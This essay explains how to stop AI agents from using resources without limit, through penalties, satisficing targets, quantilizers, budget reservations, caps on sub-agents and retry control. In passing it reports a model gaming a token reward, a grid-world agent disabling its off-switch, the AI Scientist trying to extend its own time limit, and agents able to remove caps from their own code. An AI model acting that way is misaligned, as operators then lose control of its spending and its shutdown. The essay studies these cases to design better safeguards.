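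*ATLAS* (2026) reports a small case of this in training. The developers trained a model to answer questions about images and rewarded it for using special tokens meant to help its reasoning. When they removed the penalty for overusing these tokens, the model learned to increase its reward by producing up to 18.7 of them per answer, and its accuracy on a visual test fell from 51.3% to 47.0%.

### Charging for resources

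The simplest remedy is to subtract a price for each unit of the resource, so that the agent maximises

V(r) − λ·r,

where λ is the price. The agent then has a reason to stop once another unit adds less to V than it costs.

Charging the agent for each source works only if each new source adds less to the score than the one before. Suppose instead that every source adds $1 to the value of the consultancy's score. No price would then produce a sensible report, because the agent would keep reading forever at any price below $1 and read nothing at any price above it.

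Suppose instead that the firm values a report with n sources at 100·(1 − e^(−n/20)) dollars. The first source then adds almost $5, and each later source adds less than the one before.

| Price per source | Sources read | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | No limit | Approaches $100 |
| $0.01 | 124 | $99.80 |
| $0.25 | 60 | $95.00 |
| $1 | 32 | $79.80 |
| $4 | 4 | $18.10 |
| $6 | 0 | $0 |

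The price of a source should equal its cost to the firm. If that cost is 25 cents, a price of one cent makes the agent read twice as much as it should, and a price of $6 teaches it to give up on work worth doing.

The penalty for resource use also has to cover every resource. An agent that is penalised for its own tokens but not for those of its sub-agents can raise its score by delegating everything. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems exploited their training environments, concludes that optimisation can exploit any freedom that a task leaves open. Systems in the collection took advantage of bugs in a simulated physics engine and of help from people. An agent that is penalised for tokens might similarly learn to send questions to the staff if using their time carries no penalty.

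### Length penalties for reasoning models

Developers already penalize token use when they train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The training reward is usually the task reward minus α·L, where L is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the penalty per token. In *ATLAS*, removing the length penalty made answers 43.8% longer without improving accuracy.

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tested a penalty of 0.5 times the answer's length divided by the maximum length. On a story task with only two possible answers, the penalty made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate and more concise. But the developers thought it might be difficult to balance against quality in long-form writing.

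Under the same formula, a penalty can teach a model to give up. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Reasoning to the maximum length subtracts half a point, so it beats answering at once only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points. On a hard problem where long reasoning would raise that chance from 5% to 40%, the model scores higher on average by guessing at once.

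*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a loss of this kind. Penalizing every reasoning step by the same fixed amount severely reduced accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps did better, averaging 53.4% accuracy over several tests. Weighting the penalty by step gave the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676, about a quarter fewer. A single penalty on the whole answer cut length by more than 56%, but *APR* (2026) warns that penalties this coarse can also remove steps the model needs.

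Another approach is to vary the length penalty with the difficulty of the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which the model attempts each problem several times during training. The method penalizes length more when most attempts succeed and less when most fail. This protects reasoning on hard problems, but it also penalizes long reasoning least on problems the model cannot solve at all. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents already used the most tokens on such problems.

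Most of this evidence comes from models answering a single question. *Leash* (2025), for example, tested its adaptive penalty on two compact models and left tool use and multi-turn conversations to future work. Agents differ because much of their computation goes to rereading the conversation, and a length penalty counts only what the model writes. An agent could keep its answers short by making many brief tool calls, each of which would process the whole conversation again. A penalty for agents should therefore be based on total computation, including the processing of input.

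Even a well-chosen penalty only lowers a model's average resource use, and it does not stop a particular run from going on too long.

### Targets with an upper bound

A second remedy is to stop rewarding use beyond a certain point. The agent's score becomes

min(V(r), T),

where T is the target. Aiming for a result that is good enough is known as satisficing. If the consultancy decides that 30 sources are enough, the thirty-first adds nothing to the score.

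Giving an AI a fixed target removes the reward for exceeding it, but the system may still gain by using more resources to check that it has met the target. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. Because it can never be certain that it counted correctly, it can always raise its expected score by building more equipment to check. Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for this kind of failure, in which a system turns ever more of the world into equipment for a modest goal.

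A bounded target works much better when each check also has a price. Suppose a report with 30 valid sources is worth $100, the agent is 90% sure that it has them, and each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check is then worth $5, the second $2.50, the third $1.25 and the fourth about 63 cents. If checks are free, the agent always has a reason to run another. If each check costs $1, it stops after three. The operator could also set a level of certainty, such as 95%, at which the agent treats the job as done.

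A satisficing agent may still accept any plan that reaches the target, because nothing in the target favours a modest one. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, raises an extreme case in which the agent meets its target by building another system that maximises. The DN42 agent is a more ordinary example, since its oversized plan would have met the user's request just as a smaller one would.

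### How language models handled bounded targets

An operator who states a bounded target in a prompt also depends on the model to keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, would do so in trials of 100 steps. At each step the model received a report on its situation and reward, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

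In one task, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target of 100 while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly managed this. Another task had two such quantities, which did not affect each other, and both models sometimes let one rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini behaved correctly for 41 steps, then began to consume too much of the second resource and finished 227 units over the target. In another, it raised its request by five units at almost every step, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and finished 10,978 units over.

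A third task offered two goods with diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to collect both. The model could harvest up to ten units in total per step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it took ten units of the first good and none of the second. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results, but some trials still failed in the same way. In the last task, the models harvested from a stock that regrows, and neither showed runaway harvesting. Claude took somewhat too much, and GPT-4o mini took too little.

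Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models resemble "runaway optimisers". This describes the outcomes better than it explains their cause. The supply in the two-target task was unlimited, so a system trying to maximise consumption could have asked for a million units immediately. A request that grows by five each time looks more like a model continuing the number pattern in its own message history. They list this among their hypotheses as "self-imitation drift", which would also raise an operator's costs. They also note that the tasks didn't really require the history, so repeating the trials without it would be a good test.

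The paper presents selected trials and no failure rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In the reader discussion of *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, the reason given for not averaging the results is that failures begin at different steps and can affect either objective, so averages would hide the pattern. That is a fair reason, but the team could still have counted the failed trials. The code and data are public, but there seems to be no independent replication.

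Newer models may do better. *EcoGym* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in simulated economies. In its freelancing task, one agent settled into a cycle of inspecting jobs, submitting work and restoring its energy, the kind of balance that the BioBlue models lost. But the study describes this pattern for only one agent, in a task different from BioBlue's, and it also found that performance was unstable over very long contexts.

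### Penalties for side effects

Prices and targets cover only the resources a designer has thought of. Side-effect penalties are meant to discourage large changes to the world in general, without requiring the designer to list everything that could go wrong.

One such method, attainable utility preservation, considers how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which can be chosen at random. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the agent's reward for taking action a in situation s as

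R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s).

The penalty is the sum, over all the other goals, of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,a₀)|. Qᵢ(s,a) is the best score the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and a₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. The scale is often the sum of Qᵢ(s,a₀) over the same goals.

The laboratory agent from earlier might consider renting twenty machines. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each of three unrelated goals. With the machines it could score 18, 16 and 14, because computing power helps with all of them. The penalty is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18, which is divided by a scale of 30 and multiplied by λ, so the agent loses 0.6λ. If the machines add 0.3 to its main reward, the agent rents them when λ is 0.4. When λ is 1, the penalty deters it from renting them, without the designer having to mention servers.

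Relative reachability, an older method, measures which situations the agent could still bring about. If N is the number of steps needed to reach a situation, its reachability is γ^N for some γ between 0 and 1. The penalty averages, over all situations,

max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0).

This penalty counts only losses. It applies when an agent breaks a vase, because no later action can restore the vase, but not when the agent gains a second cloud account for free. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains, which makes it better suited to preventing an agent from collecting resources.

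That difference affected the results in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which compared the methods in five small grid worlds. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests and relative reachability failed two. In one failure, the agent disabled its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown did not reduce what it could do. In the other, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back so that it broke, which cancelled the change it had made.

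However, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that counting gains can also obstruct changes that people want. An agent assigned to set up a data centre, for example, has to increase what it is able to do. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that the method still worked with a single random goal in larger simulated worlds and added only modest overhead. These worlds were still much simpler than the internet, and estimating how each action affects other goals is far harder for an agent with a web browser and a company's cloud account.

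Neither method is a good defence against simple waste. Each failed download would cost the invoice agent five cents but otherwise barely change its abilities, so the penalty would be close to zero. A price would address this waste more directly.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilization, a method that limits how hard an agent optimises. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, a trusted source of actions or plans, such as those people have used before. It ranks the plans by the agent's score and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how often the base would choose each one. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. With q = 1, it imitates the base, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans the base might produce.

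The appeal of the method is a guarantee about costs that nobody included in the score. Let D(a) be the probability that the base picks plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, Q(a) can never be more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of a plan, it follows that

expected cost = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

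The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base's. If plans from the base cost $2 on average and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's plans cost at most $200 on average. The average reaches $200 if 99% of the base's plans are free, the other 1% cost $200 each, and the score ranks that 1% highest.

This bound depends on several assumptions:

- Costs cannot be negative. If half of the base's plans cost $1,000 and the other half save $996, the average is $2, but the best-scoring 1% could all cost $1,000.
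- The operator knows that the base is cheap on average. A base of past runs that includes runaways passes them on, and may make them up to 1/q times as likely.
- The choice covers a whole plan. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply. After two steps with q = 0.01, an expensive combination could be 10,000 times as likely as under the base, which raises the bound from $200 to $20,000.

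The bound also applies only to the average cost. A $20,000 plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen under the base distribution could have a 1 in 100 chance under the quantilizer.

A bounded score can make the guarantee much tighter. Suppose the score only records whether a plan succeeds, and 60% of the base's plans do. Those plans all tie for the top score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer so that it chooses among tied plans in proportion to their probability under the base. No plan is then more than 1/0.6 times as likely as it was under the base, so the expected cost is at most $3.33, even with q = 0.01.

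Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximising agent in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Only one task met the conditions for the guarantee, and it was not the hopping task. The results are therefore encouraging about quantilizers in practice but do little to test the theory.

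Carey also proved that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score may overestimate plans by any amount but can underestimate them only up to some limit. When these limits are reversed, either full optimisation or imitation has a better guarantee. A score that leaves out some of a plan's resource use makes the plan look better than it is, so quantilizers are suited to problems like runaway use.

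Finding a base distribution is difficult in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, asks where trusted distributions would come from. One participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A simple approximation is to have a language model write many plans and then pick one at random from the best few, but with q = 0.01 this takes at least 100 plans for each decision. At five cents a plan, the agent would spend $5 on planning for a job that normally costs $2.

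*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting optimisation in general would significantly reduce performance, because it weakens an agent's planning everywhere, and doesn't expect the approach to be worth the loss. This objection is strong for research or engineering, where people want plans better than any they have seen, but weaker for a nightly invoice download. There, the operator already has a record of past runs with acceptable resource use to use as the base, and a run as good as the best tenth of them would be good enough.

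## Enforcing a cap

A hard cap limits what a single run can use, which none of these objectives does. It refuses further use once the agent reaches a limit the operator chose, usually based on past runs. The arithmetic is simple, but enforcement is harder because nobody knows the exact price of a model call until it finishes, several agents may spend at the same time, and some spending happens out of reach of the program that keeps the count.

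### Reserve, run, settle

The obvious way to enforce a cap is to add up the costs after each call and stop the agent once the total passes the limit. By then the agent has already overspent. A reservation avoids this, much as a hotel blocks an amount on a guest's card at check-in and charges the actual bill at check-out. For each call, the program that enforces the cap takes these steps:

1. It calculates the most the call could cost.
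2. It refuses the call if that amount exceeds what remains of the budget.
3. Otherwise it sets the amount aside and sends the call.
4. When the call finishes, it records the actual cost.
5. It returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

The first step is possible because the program has the whole prompt before sending it and can limit the length of the answer. Khan, who collected the catalogue of overruns, also built a tool that works this way. For OpenAI's models, the tool counts the bytes in the prompt, since a prompt never has more tokens than bytes. For Anthropic's models, it doubles its estimate, which can otherwise be too low when an agent has complicated tools. In the worst case Khan found, the true figure was 1.88 times the estimate.

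Suppose a job has a budget of 50 cents, input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10. The first call will send at most 50,000 tokens and may write at most 5,000, so the program reserves 10 + 5 = 15 cents. The call uses 40,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which cost 9 cents. The program returns the other 6 cents to the budget, and the job continues as follows.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
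|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Call 1 reserves 15 cents | $0.00 | $0.15 | $0.35 |
| Call 1 finishes and costs 9 cents | $0.09 | $0.00 | $0.41 |
| Call 2 reserves 18 cents | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.23 |
| Call 2 times out | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.23 |
| Call 3 needs 25 cents and is refused | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.23 |
| The provider's records show that call 2 cost 11 cents | $0.20 | $0.00 | $0.30 |
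| Call 3 reserves 25 cents | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Call 3 finishes and costs 20 cents | $0.40 | $0.00 | $0.10 |

The three amounts always add up to 50 cents. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, the job cannot exceed its budget.

When call 2 times out, the provider may never have received the request, or may have run it and lost the reply. The program cannot distinguish these cases, so it keeps the 18 cents reserved. If it treated the call as not having run, it would return the 18 cents and probably send the request again. If the provider ran every call but every reply got lost, 1,000 such calls would cost $110 while the program's records still showed 9 cents.

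*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the reservation pending in this situation and does not blindly resend the request. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a software layer for running agents, charges the full reservation if no better measurement is available, and never treats a timeout as evidence that nothing ran. This caution matters even more when the request is to rent a server, because sending it twice could rent two servers. Some providers accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

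Reservations also require a budget somewhat larger than the job's actual cost. The job above cost 40 cents but needed a budget of 45, because call 3 reserved 25 cents when the job had already spent 20. When Chen and colleagues set budgets from past runs, they add each call's reservation to everything spent before it and take the largest of these sums as the budget the run needed.

### Testing caps on a retry loop

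Khan compared reservations with other kinds of limit by reproducing a retry loop from a real bug report. The cap was $0.0054, about half a cent. Khan ran each combination of method and model ten times. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit of 20 (LangGraph) | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| Limit of 5 rounds (CrewAI) | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
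| Limit of 4 turns (AutoGen) | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call, in the program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check after each call, at a gateway | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation with a rough estimate | 70% | 168% | 153% |
| Reservation with a careful estimate | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The first three methods count steps, but the cost of a step varies. A limit of five rounds kept GPT-4o mini within the cap, while runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 under the same limit cost 7.5 cents on average, nearly 14 times the cap. The checks after each call counted money, but they did not stop the call that took spending over the limit. One call is a large excess over a half-cent cap but would usually be a small one over a $20 cap, so a check after each call may be good enough for a single agent whose calls are cheap.

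Reservation worked only with a careful estimate. The rough estimate was too low for prompts that included tool descriptions, so the reservation check let through calls that it should have blocked.

The 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tool refused the first call and the agent did nothing. A fairer test used Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of two cents. Reservation stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, while the five other methods exceeded it in all 30. Khan had switched off the model's randomness for these runs, so they were close to one run repeated 30 times. In a further 160 runs with different amounts of randomness, the tool never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call.

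Khan's paper is a single-author preprint that evaluates Khan's own tool. The tests cover only retry loops and involve very small sums of money, and the paper has some inconsistencies, such as giving the same figure as a mean in one place and a median in another. However, the code and data are public, and Khan estimates that repeating the live tests would cost about 50 cents. The main result is also what one would expect from the arithmetic, since a check made after a call cannot prevent that call.

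### What reservations cost, and what they miss

By default, Khan's tool reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. Over 5,190 calls, the ratio of reserved to actual cost had a mean of 6.2 and a median of 2.5. An adaptive estimate lowered the median to 2.1. Having the provider count the tokens first made the reservation almost exact but added about one to two seconds to each call.

The excess matters little for an agent that makes one call at a time, because the program holds it only while the call runs. With a $20 cap and reservations of 50 cents, the agent can always spend at least $19.50. The excess matters more when calls run in parallel. Forty sub-agents that each reserve 50 cents would tie up the whole $20, and the program would refuse a forty-first call, even if the first forty cost only $4 in total.

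The tool also works less well with very small budgets. Khan added it to Rig, a toolkit for agents, and ran 40 small tasks under a five-cent cap. The system completed 22 and refused 18, leaving almost a fifth of the money unspent.

The estimate of the maximum cost can also be too low, because some reasoning models bill for hidden tokens that never appear in the answer. Khan puts these at 5 to 50 times the visible output and warns that the usual output limit does not bound them. At $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent, but 50,000 hidden tokens would add 50 cents. The remedy is to limit hidden reasoning with the provider's setting for it and to include that limit in the amount reserved. The problem does not arise where the provider's output limit already includes hidden tokens.

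Settlement depends on accurate usage reports. Khan cites four bug reports of missing or wrong usage data in Pydantic AI, another agent toolkit. If a program cancels an answer while it is still arriving, the final usage report may never come, so the program should treat the call like a timeout. In a simulation where the provider reported only half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap. When it reported only a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the provider's bill after every three calls reduced the overruns to 593 sessions and an average of 23%.

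A program could avoid relying on usage reports by never returning the unused part of a reservation. But with reservations at four to six times the actual cost, a $20 budget would run out after about $3 to $5 of real spending.

### Where to enforce the cap

An operator can enforce a cap in several places, and each one leaves something out.

| Place | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
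| The agent's own program | Each call by each agent and sub-agent | Other programs using the same key |
| A gateway, which relays all model calls | Tokens and cost across several programs and models | Calls that go around it, and rented servers |
| The model provider | Output per call, and spending per account | Other providers, and which sub-agent is spending |
| The operating system | Processor time, memory and running time | Prices, and work on other machines |
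| The cloud account | Which servers the agent may rent, and how many | Other companies' charges, and the latest spending |

The agent's own program has the most detail about what the agent is doing, but an agent that can edit the program can remove a cap placed there. The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit in a similar way. A gateway is safer if it alone holds the password for the model, as in the design that Chen and colleagues describe. Their gateway also limits the number of tool calls, how long they run and how much they return, because a tool can do a lot of work without using any tokens.

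Khan prefers a cap at the model provider wherever it fits, because code on the operator's side cannot bypass it. But the cap covers only that provider and often applies to a whole account, so Khan recommends using it as an outer limit, with finer limits for each agent inside it. The provider is also the only party that can interrupt a model call partway through. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a framework for giving agents explicit limits, lists such interruption as a future extension that would need providers' support.

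The operating system can stop a program that uses too much memory or runs for too long. *Agent libOS* runs above the operating system and counts an agent's tokens, model calls, processor time, memory, and bytes read and written. Zhang warns that these counts do not measure what a provider will charge.

A token cap does not limit the servers that an agent rents. The laboratory agent could rent twenty machines with a few cents' worth of model calls. At $2 an hour each, the machines would add $960 a day to the cloud bill, while the agent's token count would barely change.

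A spending limit on the cloud account may act too late. Khan, relying on AWS's documentation, recommends AWS's automatic budget actions, which can cut off access to a service after spending passes a threshold. InfoQ reports that these actions use the same billing data as the alerts, and that this data can be up to a day old. A thief could therefore use a stolen key for hours before the cut-off, long enough to run up the $14,000 bill that the three-person agency received. InfoQ's account is the better guide for fast spending, so budget actions should be a backstop and not the main cap.

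Permissions work sooner because they block the action itself. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the agency's case, recommends a rule that stops the agent's account from renting expensive types of server. This would have blocked the 48-processor machines in the DN42 case. It works best if the agent has its own account, so that the rule doesn't affect anyone else's work. Schmidt also recommends an alert on the activity log, which records a new server within minutes. Permissions can also limit which models an account can use. The agency had built its chatbot for Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, but the stolen keys worked for every model on Bedrock.

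A rule about the type of server doesn't limit the number of servers, so the operator also needs a quota. Reservations can work here too if each server has an expiry time. For a $2-an-hour machine that shuts down after 12 hours, the program would reserve $24 and return the unused part if the agent finishes early. Without an expiry time, the machine's total cost has no upper limit, so the program has no definite amount to reserve.

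### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Agents that share a cap can exceed it together even if each one checks it. Khan tested this with three sub-agents that ran at the same time on one shared budget. The budget was 60 thousandths of a cent and each call cost 23, so it covered two calls. In the unlocked version, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded a cost. Each found enough money for its call, and together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 runs.

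A lock prevents this by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve part of it. The locked version never exceeded the budget in 30 runs. But it reserved 31 for each call, and two reservations would have totaled 62, so it allowed only one call even though the budget was enough for two.

Khan also tried dividing the budget in advance. Each sub-agent then had 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could start. With a budget of 100, each had 33 and all three finished. Khan wrote this version in Rust, a programming language that can stop a program from copying a value or reusing it after giving it away. A programmer who tries to let two sub-agents spend the same budget gets an error before the program can run. In Python, the lock worked equally well, but the programmer had to remember to add it.

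*Agent Contracts* divides an agent's budget among its sub-agents, which can divide their shares again. The sub-agents' budgets may not add up to more than their parent's. In a test with three agents and 50 topics, every division followed this rule. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that a sub-agent can still exceed its share in a single call, because the framework's monitor checks between actions. Khan found no overruns when the framework checked each call in advance, so the protection depends on the programmer using that check for every call.

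*Agent libOS* charges a sub-agent's resource use to that sub-agent, its parent and every agent above them. Under this rule, a parent with 100 model calls could give two sub-agents limits of 80 each. Either could use 80 if the other needed few, but together they could not exceed 100. This wastes less of the budget than a fixed division, although one busy sub-agent can leave the others with too little. When Khan let four sub-agents draw on a common budget, they stayed within it but used it unevenly, making 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls. A common budget suits interchangeable work, but a fixed division is better when each part of the job has to be finished. The evaluation of Agent libOS mostly tests permissions and recovery from crashes, so it is weak evidence that the budgeting works.

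Chen and colleagues give budgets to subtasks instead of sub-agents. A trusted program divides the job into a fixed set of subtasks before the agent starts, and each subtask receives one budget, once. An agent that has used up its budget cannot get another by retrying, restarting, changing its name or starting a copy of itself. Before the next subtask can begin, the program checks the business's own records to confirm that the last one was completed. But the operator has to know the subtasks in advance, which is realistic for customer service and much less so for research.

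On simulated customer-service tasks without an attack, the system used about as many tokens as an ordinary agent and completed about as many tasks. It reduced token use by up to 77% when tools returned very large outputs, but by at most 5% when they returned false error messages. The 5% figure is weak evidence about real retry loops, because the test used at most four false errors per task, too few for a runaway to develop.

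Enforcing a cap is harder when sub-agents run on different machines. A message that grants a sub-agent $5 might arrive twice, or a machine might crash after spending the money but before reporting it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* treats these as problems that remain even when the budget was divided correctly. Khan's tool works only within one program. A shared service could keep the budget for several machines, but the paper only sketches and prototypes one.

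### Soft caps and automatic top-ups

A soft cap triggers a warning or a request for approval, so it is only useful if someone responds in time. If the invoice agent had emailed its operator after spending $20 on Friday night, the email might have gone unread until Monday, when the bill was $540. A soft cap works well when it is paired with a higher hard cap. The operator could set a warning at $20 and a stop at $50, which leaves time to raise the limit if the job is worth the extra money.

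A prepaid balance acts as a hard cap only if nothing refills it, and Albergotti's automatic top-ups kept refilling his. Anyone who uses automatic top-ups therefore needs a weekly or monthly cap on the total amount added.

A cap that resets has a similar weakness. With a limit of $20 a day, the invoice agent could spend up to $80 between Friday night and Monday morning, because the weekend run spans four calendar days. It could spend about $600 in a month if nobody noticed. Stopping a runaway job requires a limit on its total spending, because a daily limit only slows it.

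### Stopping halfway through a task

A hard cap also stops useful work. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the tools that make agents process long answers repeatedly, tested 24 workflows with a fixed cap of 10 cents, and 13 succeeded. When the agent could get a larger budget by showing evidence of progress, 22 succeeded. This was a small test with one model, and a higher fixed cap might have closed much of the gap. Still, extending a budget in return for progress is a sensible compromise if there is a reliable way to measure progress and a final limit that progress cannot raise.

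Stopping an agent at its cap can waste the money already spent and cause other harm. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system and reaches its cap after 6,000. The records are now split between two systems, and restarting the agent from the beginning could duplicate the first 6,000. Reservation helps a little, because the program refuses the next call instead of interrupting one that is running. But most tasks take many actions, so refusing a call can still leave the work half done.

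One solution is to keep some of the budget for recovery. Chen and colleagues set aside a fixed share at the start that nothing can refill. After a stop, a trusted program checks which actions took place. It keeps the completed ones and allows a retry only if it can confirm that an action did not happen. The researchers tested this with the model Qwen3.8-Flash under three attacks designed to waste tokens.

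| Attack | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted text that stays in the context | 21% | 58% |
| Very large tool outputs | 23% | 64% |
| False error messages | 31% | 55% |

Recovery used between 19% and 39% of the money set aside for it. Results without recovery were very poor. Even under the most intense version of the first attack, an agent with no budget limit completed 57% of its tasks, though it used more tokens. A cap that simply stops the agent can therefore prevent more useful work than the attack does.

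Servers that an agent has rented keep running after the agent stops, and restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would not shut them down. An ordinary program can shut down the servers without using any tokens if it has kept a list of what the agent rented and has its own permission to end the rentals.

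## Watching for feedback loops

Monitoring can stop a faulty run before it reaches a cap. Ten failed downloads, for example, would have shown that something was wrong with the invoice agent long before it reached a $20 cap. Monitoring can also catch runs that stay under every cap but achieve nothing. Many of these runs involve a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output changes its own later input, workload or measured success.

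### Loop gain

Suppose a company has one agent that fixes software faults and another that checks each fix and files a ticket for every new fault it finds. The loop gain, g, is the average number of new tasks that one task causes. A single ticket leads to g more tickets on average, those lead to g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the total settles at

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

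| Loop gain | Total tickets after 20 generations | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 21 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 64 | No limit |

Small changes in the gain matter a lot when it is close to 1. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the work, and raising it to 1 makes the work endless. An operator can estimate the gain by comparing the number of tickets people filed with the number the agents handled. If people filed 1,000 and the agents handled 5,000, the gain is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

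A short test can miss a gain above 1 because some chains of tickets end by luck. Suppose each fix causes 1.1 new tickets on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution. About 82% of chains that start from one ticket would die out. A developer who tried five tickets would have a 38% chance of seeing all five chains end.

In a simple retry loop, each failure causes exactly one more attempt, so the gain is 1 and the work continues indefinitely without growing. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for unbounded loops. Its tool traces the paths by which a program can return to a model call or tool call and checks whether a limit covers each path. The study confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, including 17 retry loops, 16 loops of tool calls and 14 conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In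 an assistant published by NVIDIA, whenever the model returns an empty answer, the program asks for "a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on retries.

Many of these loops could end, but in 26 of them, stopping depended on the model's output. Hou and colleagues don't count this as a limit, because the loop continues for as long as the model keeps outputting tool calls. Limiting a sub-agent to ten turns doesn't bound the total either if an outer loop can call it any number of times. The study shows that these programs could loop forever, but not that they have done so. It also covers only loops visible in the code, so the true number of projects at risk is probably higher.

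### How retries multiply

When several layers of software each retry failed calls, the retries multiply. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, gives the example of a web page that calls a frontend server, which calls a backend server, which calls an overloaded database. The page, frontend and backend each try four times before giving up, so one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls.

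Agents add further layers of retries. OpenAI's Python library, for example, retries a failed call twice by default. The agent's program may retry on top of that, and the model may then respond to the error message by requesting the same action again.

The extra load from retries is easy to miss in normal operation. If one attempt in ten fails and the caller retries until it succeeds, each attempt causes 0.1 new ones on average, for a total of 1.11 attempts per request. If nine in ten fail, the total is 10. Retries therefore add the most work when the service is least able to handle it.

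Google recommends against retrying at several layers. It advises limiting the retries for each request and waiting longer after each failure, with some randomness so that callers don't all retry at once. It also suggests a retry budget for a whole server, such as 60 retries a minute, beyond which failed requests are not retried. Programs should not retry permanent errors. The invoice agent's error was permanent because the supplier's old login page was not coming back.

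### When overload outlasts its cause

Retries can also keep a service overloaded long after the original trigger, such as a surge in traffic, has gone. Researchers call this a metastable failure, and retries are one of the effects that can sustain it.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. After a small surge, the server uses its spare capacity to clear the backlog. But if the backlog makes requests wait more than four steps, clients send each one at least twice, and the normal 30 requests become at least 60. The server can't keep up, so the wait grows and causes even more retries.

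*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, describes metastable failures as rare, but they can be severe. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 of them at 11 organisations and found that retries kept more than half of them going. One at IBM lasted over three days. Engineers usually recovered by cutting the load directly, for example by dropping requests.

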